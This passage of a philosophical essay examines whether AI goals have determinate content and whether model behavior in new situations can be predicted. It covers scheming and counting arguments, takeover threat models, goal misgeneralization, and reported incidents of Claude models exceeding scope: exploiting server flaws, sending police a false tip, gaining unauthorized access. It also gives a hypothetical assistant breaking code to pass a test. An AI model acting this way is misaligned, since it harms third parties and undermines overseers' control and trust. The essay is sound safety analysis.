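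Goal content might also matter for reasons other than behavior. If an AI system gives people false information, they may want to know whether it lied or made an error. If its goal has no determinate content, that question may have no answer, which they would probably find unsatisfying. Whether the system will mislead them again is a separate question that does have an answer.

### From every scenario to the likely ones

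The footnote is about behavior in *any* scenario, while the claim about alignment is about the scenarios a system is *likely* to encounter. Two goals can lead to the same behavior in every likely scenario but different behavior in an unlikely one, and the difference between the goals may then have very large practical consequences. The deflationist needs a separate reason for leaving out the unlikely scenarios.

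Belrose and Pope's reason is that reductionism makes a system's goals easy to predict. They argue that nearly all AI systems learn to imitate some distribution of training data. If the data illustrate behavior that people would describe as pursuing a goal, a system that has learned the data well will behave as if it pursued a similar goal. In CoinRun, this method predicts two different goals, because a successful run through a training level illustrates both getting the coin and getting to the end. Belrose accepts that the open question is whether good behavior in training carries over to new situations, and thinks the evidence from language models is encouraging. That may be a good bet, but it doesn't follow from reductionism, since a goal realist could make the same bet on the same evidence.

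"Likely" is also the wrong standard when some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose one input in a million leads a system to do something disastrous. A test on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the real deployment distribution has about a 99% chance of missing the problem. If people use the system a billion times, it will receive about a thousand such inputs.

### Carlsmith's more cautious version

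In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith defends a version of the argument that avoids this mistake. He thinks it quite plausible that AI systems have "alien" motivations, a mix of drives and rules of thumb that match no human concept. He argues that such a system can still be safe if its motivations together produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Dangerous inputs are those that give the system an opportunity to go "rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. They include unlikely inputs if the system meets them, but odd behavior on harmless inputs does not make the system unsafe.

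His example is a pair of AI systems, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in certain other cases. Suppose the first system is safe partly because honesty stops it from lying to gain power. The second may be just as safe if the two concepts still agree when it has a chance to gain power by lying. People have a mild form of the same problem. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be honest, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to cheat in the same situation.

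Honesty and schmonesty lead to different behavior in some cases, so the systems' behavior could reveal which system has which. This is therefore an example of underdetermination, which Carlsmith argues can be harmless.

Carlsmith compares the problem to recognizing cats. Image classifiers make mistakes that people would not, and an attacker can exploit these by slightly altering a picture, but the classifiers are often reliable enough on new photographs. He thinks that rejecting rogue options is more like sorting photographs than like producing the most catlike image possible. Small errors in a concept probably do more damage when a system searches for whatever fits the concept best than when it uses the concept to rule options out. He would like to see a rigorous argument either way.

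The essay is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith sets out their argument, training will leave AI systems with strange drives that happened to earn reward. The world such a system would most want is worthless by human standards, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it. Yudkowsky and Soares think at least one of such a system's many drives is likely to be open-ended, meaning the system could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

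They support this with an analogy to evolution. Our ancestors had drives for things like sex and calories, which led them to have children in the conditions of the time. Condoms later showed that these drives were not aimed at reproduction. The analogy is awkward for Belrose and Pope, who also appeal to evolution. Selection produced people who behaved "rightly" in the situations they were likely to meet, but their descendants changed those situations by inventing condoms.

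Carlsmith's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares show only that a system's good behavior will not carry over *perfectly* to new situations. A system with alien motivations might still follow instructions on dangerous inputs, or it might fail to follow them in some bizarre way that has nothing to do with seizing power. He adds that current AI systems already behave fairly well in many unfamiliar situations. If strange drives produced that behavior, then having strange drives does not by itself rule out good behavior in new situations.

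Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but thinks developers might prevent it. They could increase a system's abilities only while it had no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it such an opportunity. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that it could not tell the supervised cases from the others. These are proposals rather than results, and both require developers to know a good deal about which situations the system is in.

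He concedes that alien motivations make it harder to predict what a system will do in a given case, and so harder to be sure it will behave safely the first time it matters. The maze agents are a small example of this difficulty, since they chose a green line when "yellow" seemed the obvious description of their goal. He also concedes that it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to keep systems smarter than people from seizing power, and hopes that anyone who has to do so will soon find an alternative.

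### Situations that nobody can list beforehand

Carlsmith's standard is right, but nobody can apply it in advance, because the dangerous inputs a system "actually meets" are known only after it has met them. Belrose and Pope's fourth premise has the same weakness. To train and test for good behavior in deployment, developers have to guess what deployment will contain, and they can leave out a variation that matters. In CoinRun, the training levels never varied the coin's position.

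The system's own actions make guessing harder. Write $D(\pi)$ for the set of inputs that a system meets if it follows policy $\pi$. Good behavior in deployment requires that

$$\pi(x) \text{ is acceptable for every } x \in D(\pi).$$

Developers cannot first list the inputs a policy will receive and then train it to handle them, because the inputs depend on the policy. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that stops at the permeable wall never sees what is beyond it, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained went through every time. A system that can send messages and run programs on other people's computers has far more ways to cause situations that its developers did not plan for.

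Some inputs are also too dangerous to use in a test, because a system given a real opportunity to do harm may take it. A test can use a fake opportunity instead, but a system that can tell it is fake may behave differently than it would with a real one.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites. For example, they exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around a requirement for a token or a fee to access data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, although the company says the real-world impact was minimal.

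Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a false tip. Anthropic's instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that they "did not rule out form submissions". Because the pages were chosen at random, nobody could have reviewed the situations beforehand.

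More serious incidents occurred in tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The incidents count against plans that depend on keeping a system away from dangerous inputs until it has passed its tests, because the testers believed they were doing that.

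The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately turned on internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also turned off live access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. These precautions make the tests safer but less like the conditions in which people use the models.

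### Does this objection need indeterminacy?

Even if each of these models had a goal with fully determinate content, Anthropic would still not have known which webpages would come up, or that one of its models would fill in a police form. If the content were indeterminate but the models' policies and the websites were the same, the models would have seen the same pages and done the same things. The objection to the deflationist's argument rests on what developers don't know about a system's future inputs and its responses to them, so it is equally strong whether or not the content is determinate.

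An indeterminist might reply that a determinate goal would at least have let developers predict an agent's behavior despite this ignorance. If they knew that the agent sought the coin, they could expect it to do so in levels they had never thought of. They can hardly rely on a goal with no determinate content for such predictions.

But knowledge of how the agent works is what justifies such an expectation. If a biologist finds that any small, dark, moving thing makes the frog's neurons fire and its tongue shoot out, she can predict what it will do with a pellet without deciding whether those neurons represent flies or dots. Even if she knew that the frog aims at flies, she would still have to find out what it mistakes for a fly.

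The deflationist has a harder time with a possibility Carlsmith mentions, that a system's concepts may stop fitting the world as its understanding improves. An AI system might avoid lying, but have a concept of lying that depends on a roughly Newtonian picture of the world. If it then learns something like quantum mechanics, the old concept no longer applies in the same way. Perhaps nothing about it ever determined which acts would count as lies under the new picture. If so, the concept's content was indeterminate, and the system is now in a situation where this seems to matter.

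Even here, the system will still treat some acts as lies and others as permissible. Which acts it avoids will depend on its network, what it has learned, and perhaps chance, so its developers again don't know a fact about its behavior. The indeterminist can explain why working out what the old concept really meant won't reveal that fact, but a deflationist would already have told the developers not to look there.

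## The argument that behavior in new situations cannot be predicted in principle

Developers who don't know what an AI system will do in a new situation usually hope to find out by testing it more widely or studying its internal workings. Marcus Arvan argues that neither method can ever succeed. His January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American summarizes a proof from his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. If the proof works, it is an equal problem for deflationists, who want to check a system's behavior, and goal realists, who want to find its inner goal.

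### Endlessly many rules that fit

The argument has six steps:

1. People can put a language model into endlessly many situations, so it could have learned any of endlessly many *functions*, or rules that give a response to each situation.
2. Researchers can find out which function it has learned only from evidence, by watching what it does or examining its internal workings.
3. All their evidence comes from a tiny share of the possible situations, and all of it comes from the past.
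4. For every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned functions fit it equally well and differ only later or in situations nobody has tested.
5. So no evidence can show that the model has learned an aligned function.
6. Because the misaligned functions are so much more numerous, the model has probably learned one of them.

Strictly, the number of functions is finite, because a model accepts text only up to some maximum length and has a limited number of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a finite version of step 4 with a simple counting argument. If there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and someone has observed the outputs for $m$ of the inputs, then exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations. For any other input, the same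 number of those functions give each possible output.

In their example, an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns every number unchanged, and so gives 0 for 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and only one in 19 of them gives 0 for 0. One of the others is

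$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

where "mod 19" means taking the remainder after dividing by 19. It matches all three observations and gives 9 for 0.

### Emeralds that turn blue

Arvan's misaligned functions follow the pattern of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because $t$ has not yet arrived, also grue. The puzzle is why we take these emeralds as evidence that emeralds will still be green after $t$, and not as evidence that they will be blue.

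Whether a hypothesis about emeralds mentions a date depends on the language it is stated in. This is Goodman's response to the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before $t$ and green after it) would need a date to state our hypothesis that emeralds are always green, because they would have to say that emeralds are grue until $t$ and bleen from then on.

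Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying and reasoning. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the puzzle to machine learning, also discusses an evolutionary explanation, that noticing green things helped our ancestors survive. This may explain the habit, but it can't justify relying on it after $t$, since noticing grue things would have helped our ancestors just as much. Ebtekar and colleagues prove more generally that past success at choosing between hypotheses, because it is itself a limited set of observations, fits infinitely many claims about which choices will succeed next.

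To build a misaligned function on Goodman's pattern, take an aligned function $f$ and any harmful way of behaving, $g$:

$$f_t(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{before time } t,\\ g(x) & \text{after it.}\end{cases}$$

Each choice of $t$ and $g$ gives another rival to $f$, and no observation made before $t$ counts against any of them.

An emerald could turn blue at $t$ without any warning, but a language model whose weights no longer change has no internal clock. It can start lying at midnight only if something in its input shows that midnight has passed, and testers can write a later date into the input today. But they may be unable to supply convincing evidence that the model now has power over humanity, which was the other half of Arvan's condition. So the main worry is about inputs that testers can't produce, rather than about the passage of time.

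### Doubts about evidence and doubts about meaning

Arvan also draws on Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. In Scientific American, he adds that giving a model a goal such as "what human beings prefer" is no use, because the model might learn a misaligned interpretation of it. He says that we would learn of the misinterpretation after the model misbehaved. If the model's behavior can reveal its interpretation, then there was already a fact about which interpretation it had learned, and the earlier evidence was not enough to settle it. That would make this a case of underdetermination, although it sounds like a claim that the goal's meaning is indeterminate.

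All six steps can be read as claims about evidence. The functions $f$ and $f_t$ require different behavior after $t$, so by Moore's definition the choice between them can't be indeterminate. Kripke's sceptic can't strengthen the argument, because he starts by granting complete knowledge of behavior and so can't show that such knowledge is impossible.

Arvan's remarks on interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, come closer to a claim about meaning. Anthropic reported that it had isolated millions of concepts inside a language model, and Arvan denies this. Such reports do warrant caution because, as Srinivas points out in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, one can transform a network's internal features until they are unintelligible without changing what the network does.

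A simple case shows how. Suppose that one layer of a network produces a list of numbers $h$, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, replace $h$ with $Ah$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. Then

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh,$$

so the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. If a researcher had found "honesty" in the third number of $h$, it may now be spread over all of them. Perhaps no fact makes one of these descriptions the right list of the model's concepts. But they all predict the same outputs, so this freedom gives nobody a reason to expect a surprise.

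### What "in principle" could mean

Someone who says that a model's behavior can't be predicted in principle might mean that no fact settles what it will do. They might mean that there is such a fact, but nobody can learn it without running the model. Or they might mean only that there is little evidence on which to base a forecast.

A language model writes by calculation. It uses its weights to give each possible next piece of text a probability, and then a random-number generator picks one. A generator that starts from the same seed makes the same picks. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input and $s$ for the seed, the output is

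$$y = F(\theta, x, s).$$

The formula contains no term for goal content. The output $y$ would be the same whether philosophers discovered exactly what the model's concept of truth refers to or proved that nothing determines what it refers to. Small differences in how computers round numbers can change the output in practice, but those are physical differences too. So indeterminate content cannot by itself make the output of a fixed network indeterminate.

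Developers may keep training a model after releasing it, and Arvan warns that it could then learn misaligned concepts. Today's weights don't determine what such a model will do next year, because that also depends on data nobody has collected yet and on random choices in later training. Given the data and those choices, the new weights can be calculated, again without any mention of content. Developers can also stop changing the weights, or test each new version before releasing it.

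### Does one have to run the system to know?

*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a more serious argument for the idea that we can learn what a system will do only by running it. It applies the concept of *computational irreducibility*, which ecologists have used to explain why ecosystems are so hard to predict. A system is irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it run through every step in between. The Earth's orbit is not irreducible in this sense, because an astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment. The essay argues that advanced AI systems interacting with their surroundings will plausibly be irreducible. As a cautionary example, it cites the Human Brain Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its smallest parts upward and achieved little.

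Irreducible systems can be fully deterministic, so this argument assumes that there is a fact to be learned about what the system will do. Running a fixed network is often easy. Developers can copy it, give the copy an input in isolation and see what comes out. But they can't copy the rest of the world, and according to the essay, the run must take place in the exact environment where the system will work, which makes it too late to be a safety test.

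But useful predictions don't have to be detailed. A reader of the essay replied that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Whether an AI system will try to kill people may be a similarly coarse question. According to the essay, coarse predictions can hold up in new conditions, as physicists' predictions about the pressure of a gas do, but they will probably cover very little. The support for this limit is mainly analogies from biology, which leave open whether the questions that matter most for safety have coarse answers.

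ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is trying to get such answers from a network's structure. It plans to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe that remains reliable even in adversarial conditions, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC works from the principle that, for any network design, some method that uses the network's structure can estimate its average behavior at least as well as running it on samples. It has found methods that do far better than sampling in some cases. But the principle concerns *random* networks of a given design, so extending the methods to a trained language model is much harder.

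### What the weights add to the evidence

Arvan treats examining a network as another way of collecting a small sample of observations. This is wrong for the weights themselves, because two functions that differ on even one input can't come from the same weights run in the same way. So a developer who has the weights has evidence, before midnight, that fits only one of "tell the truth" and "tell the truth until midnight", whereas nobody has comparable evidence about emeralds.

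The difficulty is working out what the weights imply. For an agent in a five-cell corridor, we can list its move in each cell. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text has about $10^{470}$ possible inputs that are 100 pieces long. Nobody will ever run them all, so researchers need to find the dangerous inputs, or show that there are none, without trying every input. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that they can anticipate a network's response to unfamiliar inputs only if they study how the network is organized as a whole. Gaining that understanding may prove too hard for large models, but Arvan's counting of functions doesn't show that it is impossible.

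A follower of Goodman could reply that computers themselves might stop doing arithmetic correctly at midnight. No evidence rules this out, but the same doubt applies to pocket calculators, so it is not specific to AI.

### From "infinitely many" to "likely"

Even if researchers couldn't use the weights at all, it wouldn't follow that a model is probably misaligned. Imagine one good rule, on which a model never turns against people, and for each future day $n$ a bad rule on which it turns against them that day. There are infinitely many bad rules, but they can't all be equally probable, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up either to zero or to infinity. Any assignment of probabilities has to favor some of them. One possible assignment gives the good rule 0.9 and the rule for day $n$ a probability of $0.1 \times 2^{-n}$. The total is

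$$0.9 + 0.1\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots\right) = 1,$$

and the good rule is nine times as probable as all its rivals together. Another assignment could give it one chance in a million. The number of rivals doesn't tell us which to use.

With a finite number of functions, equal probabilities are possible, but they make learning impossible. In the example with 19 numbers, every answer for 0 had a probability of 1/19 before the three observations and still has it afterward. For a language model, equal probabilities would mean that its answer to the next untested prompt will almost certainly be gibberish rather than a cunning lie, since very few possible outputs are cunning lies. Language models regularly give sensible answers to new prompts, so training evidently doesn't pick functions this way.

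Belrose and Pope built a parody on this fact. The target of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* was the argument that training will probably produce "schemers" (systems that behave well in order to pursue other goals later) because so many different goals could lead a system to scheme. They compared it with a network learning to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 problems, the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

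$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

Of the functions that fit the network's 992 training answers, the share that would get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Networks trained on this task do generalize, even though, by counting, they should memorize the 992 answers and fail at nearly everything else. Wider networks also usually generalize better, although counting suggests that larger networks should generalize worse because they can represent more functions.

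Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and close to chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same data produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data, although many networks with very similar weights did badly. Something about the training method favors networks that do well on new data.

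The parody's new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems, which limits what it shows about alignment. CoinRun agents also did well on new levels like those they were trained on, but they ran past the coin when it was moved. A bias toward functions that generalize within the training distribution can still favor the wrong function outside it.

### Indifference and its paradoxes

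Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. The principle works for dice, they say, because people design dice to land on each side equally often. In other cases, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives any event a 50% chance.

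Bertrand's paradox is a standard example. Someone draws a random straight line across a circle, and we want to know how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if they choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if they choose a random distance from the center, and 1/4 if they choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Likewise, someone counting the possible outcomes of training could count functions, goals or settings of the weights, and get a different answer each time.

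The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested saving the principle by applying it only to the variables that explain the others. If an inner goal explained everything a system does, we might then be allowed to count goals but not behaviors. This is how goal realism entered the dispute, and why Belrose and Pope argued against it.

Carlsmith, who had not relied on strictly equal probabilities, replied with an example. We know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he quite likely ate Chinese food, and odd to be confident that he didn't. If we later learn that Bob prefers Mexican food, we should change our minds. On this view, a count is a weak starting point for people who know little about what training favors, and evidence about training can quickly outweigh it.

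This is a fair defense of taking the possibility of scheming seriously, but it doesn't support Arvan's much stronger conclusion that misalignment remains overwhelmingly likely whatever evidence comes in.

### Counting with weights

Other readers thought that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave the example of data points on a straight line. Counting functions seems to favor memorizing the points over learning the line, because a program that memorizes them can do anything elsewhere. Counting programs gives more weight to simple functions like the line, because one can add any amount of idle code to the shortest program for the line and get a huge number of others. The count then no longer predicts that networks will memorize.

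There is some evidence that networks have this kind of bias. Ebtekar and colleagues report a proof that, in wide networks, disproportionately many settings of the weights compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. They add that nobody yet knows whether this extends to favoring short programs in general. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a discussion of language models and linguistics, makes the related point that what a large network learns depends less on which functions it can represent than on softer biases toward some of them.

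Unwanted functions might still outweigh wanted ones in a weighted count, and commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay debated this using CoinRun. One found it striking that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels was enough to make agents seek it. The commenter supposed that the astronomically many crazy functions that also fit those levels were more complicated than seeking the coin. Another answered that, on any reasonable account of which functions networks tend to learn, those that fit the data but do something unwanted elsewhere still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The first replied that this would seem to rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and language models that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover.

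In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to turn an unwanted result into the wanted one, so the weighting doesn't reliably favor either the designers' goal or its rivals.

Another reply in the same discussion is harder to answer with CoinRun. A system that understands it is in training, and wants something unrelated to its task, may do best by giving the right answers until training ends. Nearly every goal would then fit the training data, however varied, and the simplest goal that fits could be almost anything. The commenter who made this point thought such scheming was far beyond CoinRun agents, and was unsure whether it was a good way to think about current language models. The commenter added that if such scheming is not a real possibility, counting arguments provide almost no evidence for doom.

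Goodman's worry about language applies here too, because "simple" could mean simple in a language with a word for "grue". Belrose and Pope make a similar objection to arguments that schemers have simpler goals. It is hard to say whose language should count for emeralds, but we don't need to decide this for networks, because their design and training method physically determine which functions they tend to learn, whatever we call simple. Researchers can train many agents with different seeds and see how often each outcome occurs, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with their maze agents. "Bright in the green grid" sounds about as artificial as "grue", but many of those networks evidently learned it easily.

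### A problem of induction

The part of Arvan's argument that doesn't depend on counting is sound. Good results in tests don't guarantee good behavior elsewhere, and anyone who expects such behavior is relying on assumptions about what training favors or on knowledge of how the network works. Ebtekar and colleagues show that every method of learning from data needs an assumption of this kind, which the data can't supply.

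The problem would remain even if meanings were determinate. Suppose we knew that a model's concept of truth had exactly the same content as ours. We still wouldn't know whether its weights contain an exception that applies once it gains power. We would need to search the weights for that exception whether or not the concept had determinate content.

Arvan's own proposal has the same problem. He concludes that the only way to keep AI systems adequately aligned is how we keep people aligned, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. This assumes that systems which have responded to deterrents so far will continue to respond, but the evidence for that also fits the rule "respond to deterrents until midnight, and then ignore them".

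## How well an attributed goal predicts behavior in new situations

Knowing what someone wants can make their behavior much easier to predict. A passenger who knows that a taxi driver is heading for the airport can predict most of the turns, and a detour if a road closes, without knowing anything about the driver's brain. Developers would like to predict a model's behavior from its goal in the same way when they can't list its future inputs or work out from its weights what it will do.

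This suggests a weaker claim about indeterminacy than the ones considered so far. Perhaps a network's output never depends on what its goals are about, but people still lose a useful way to predict its behavior if there is no fact about what the network wants.

### Treating a machine as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the *intentional stance*. The forecaster treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. For example, we can predict a chess program's reply by looking for the best move. Predicting it from the program's code or the physics of the computer would take far longer, but would still work if the program had a bug.

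*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) roughly summarizes Dennett's view as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well that description models its behavior. But Dennett thought the patterns in behavior were objective. He imagined Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle in our bodies but never noticed that people want things, and he thought they would be missing something real.

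In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett also accepted a kind of indeterminacy, in which two interpretations of a person could both work fairly well yet make different predictions, with no deeper fact about which one gives the person's real beliefs. This differs from Quine's rabbit example, where the rival translations agree about what the speaker would say.

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied in 2023 steered a mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Perhaps neither is its real goal. But the mouse still went somewhere in every maze, and distances within the maze predicted where better than the assumption that it wanted the cheese. Someone who insisted on choosing between the two goals would have made worse forecasts than someone who set the question aside and used the distances.

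### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues adopted a way of turning the intentional stance into a calculation, which Laurent Orseau and others had developed in 2018. It compares two explanations of a *trajectory* $\tau$, a record of what a system did. On one explanation, the system is an "agent" that acts to earn reward under some reward function $R$. On the other, it is a "device" that follows some rule $d$ without pursuing anything. Nobody knows which $R$ or $d$ to try, so the method averages over all the candidates:

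$$P(\tau\mid\text{agent})=\sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau\mid R), \qquad P(\tau\mid\text{device})=\sum_d \eta(d)\,p(\tau\mid d).$$

Here $p(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with reward function $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$. The weights $\eta$ are the *prior*, the probabilities the forecaster assigns to the candidates before seeing any behavior. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent average is, on the whole, higher than the device average.

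The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. They wrote rules to generate the paths instead of training networks, so the test shows only whether the calculation sorts clear cases correctly. In the middle columns of the table, a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | $-\log P(\tau\mid\text{agent})$ | $-\log P(\tau\mid\text{device})$ | Probability of "agent" |
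|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Under this calculation, the path to the old square is as goal-directed as the path to the real goal, and the wandering path is a failure of competence. This matches the distinction between a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and one that walks into an enemy.

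The agent explanation does well because it has to specify only the goal. If about 400 squares are equally likely to be the goal, each starts with a probability of about 1 in 400, and the goal then accounts for the whole path. An alternative explanation is a device that lists one of four moves for every square. If all such lists are equally likely, the chance that one gives the right moves along a ten-step path is 1 in $4^{10}$, or about one in a million.

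But this depends on the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed rule, which copies what a goal-seeker would do, is also a device, and for a forecaster who gave it a high prior probability, it would explain the path just as well. The devices that Langosco and colleagues used registered only whether the square in front of them was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, so they could not have planned a route. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in large environments.

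Xu and Rivera avoid listing goals. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One draws a reward function and then a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it, and the other simply draws a policy. A policy's goal-directedness is then

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid \text{random reward function})}{P(\pi\mid \text{random policy})}.$$

In the five-cell corridor, suppose that only the two ends can carry a reward or a penalty. Then it never makes sense to step into the left end from cell 2 but pace between cells 3 and 4 when starting there, because if the left end is worth reaching from cell 2, it is also worth reaching from cell 3. A policy that does this has a $G$ of zero. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate such ratios in 10,000 small random environments, and the most informative clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. However, a high $G$ doesn't show which goal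 a policy is good at reaching, so it isn't enough to predict where the agent will go.

### What indeterminacy does to the forecast

The agents-and-devices method supplies it by updating the prior. For two reward functions,

$$\frac{\eta(R_1\mid\tau)}{\eta(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid R_1)}{p(\tau\mid R_2)}\times\frac{\eta(R_1)}{\eta(R_2)}.$$

In CoinRun, $R_1$ could be "right-hand end" and $R_2$ could be "coin". On the original levels, both reward functions give every path the same score, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the forecaster's odds don't change. The fraction changes when someone moves the coin and the agent runs past it. A common assumption is that $p(\tau\mid R)$ is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the path's total reward. If the two goals are about equally easy to reach by luck, a single run past the moved coin favors "right-hand end" by a factor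 of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A forecaster who started at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the coin would now be at 22 to 1 against it.

That factor depends on the size of the reward, which is arbitrary. If the designers had set the reward at 1 point instead of 10, the factor would have been only 2.7, although the best policy would have been the same. The gridworld test avoids this problem by assuming that an agent takes the best action except when it acts at random, and by averaging over all rates of random action.

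To forecast a new trajectory $\tau'$, the forecaster averages over the goals that remain:

$$p(\tau'\mid\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau'\mid R)\,\eta(R\mid\tau).$$

Suppose a forecaster lists "coin" and "undetached coin part" as separate goals. Each trajectory has the same probability under both goals, so only their combined weight affects the forecast. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 lead to the same forecast as 0.4 and 0.4. If no fact makes one of them the agent's real goal, no fact determines how to divide the 0.8 between them, but the forecaster doesn't need to divide it.

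A forecaster can go wrong by giving equal weight to every *description* of a goal. If the list contains "coin" and "right-hand end", each gets half. Adding "coin part" raises the coin's share to two-thirds, even though "coin part" predicts the same behavior as "coin". The gridworld has a mild form of this problem because its list of goals contains every square and also "wherever the goal is", and these overlap when the goal is in its usual square. The forecaster can avoid the mistake by combining goals that predict the same behavior before assigning weights.

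### One goal in training, several tendencies afterward

A forecast based on a goal can fail even when no facts are hidden and the goal's meaning is clear. For example, a coding assistant might have two tendencies: it adds the features users ask for, and when a test fails, it changes whatever will make the test pass. In training, the tests check the requested features, so both tendencies lead to the same code, and "it wants to write working code" predicts the assistant's behavior well. If a user then supplies a faulty test, the assistant could follow the first tendency and leave the working code alone, or follow the second and break the code to pass the test. What it does depends on which tendency is stronger in that context.

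Someone who knew both tendencies and their strengths would know everything relevant to the forecast. "It wants to write working code" gave the wrong prediction because it was a short summary of two tendencies that happened to coincide in training. A longer goal, such as "working code, unless a test is failing", would predict this case correctly, but with enough added exceptions the goal would be as long as a list of the tendencies.

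Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models by their tendencies rather than goals. A "cognitive pattern" is a computation inside a model that particular contexts can activate and that influences the model's actions. He quotes the example of a robot with a pattern for grabbing trash, which becomes active when the robot's trash detector responds to something near the center of its view. Betley thinks a vocabulary closer to how training works may help researchers predict and align models, and he judges vocabularies by whether they help with this.

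Looking inside a model doesn't automatically show which description is better. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. When researchers probed a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, the results depended heavily on how they labeled the board. A probe for "true" might also be detecting "widely believed by experts", since both labels would apply to mostly the same sentences.

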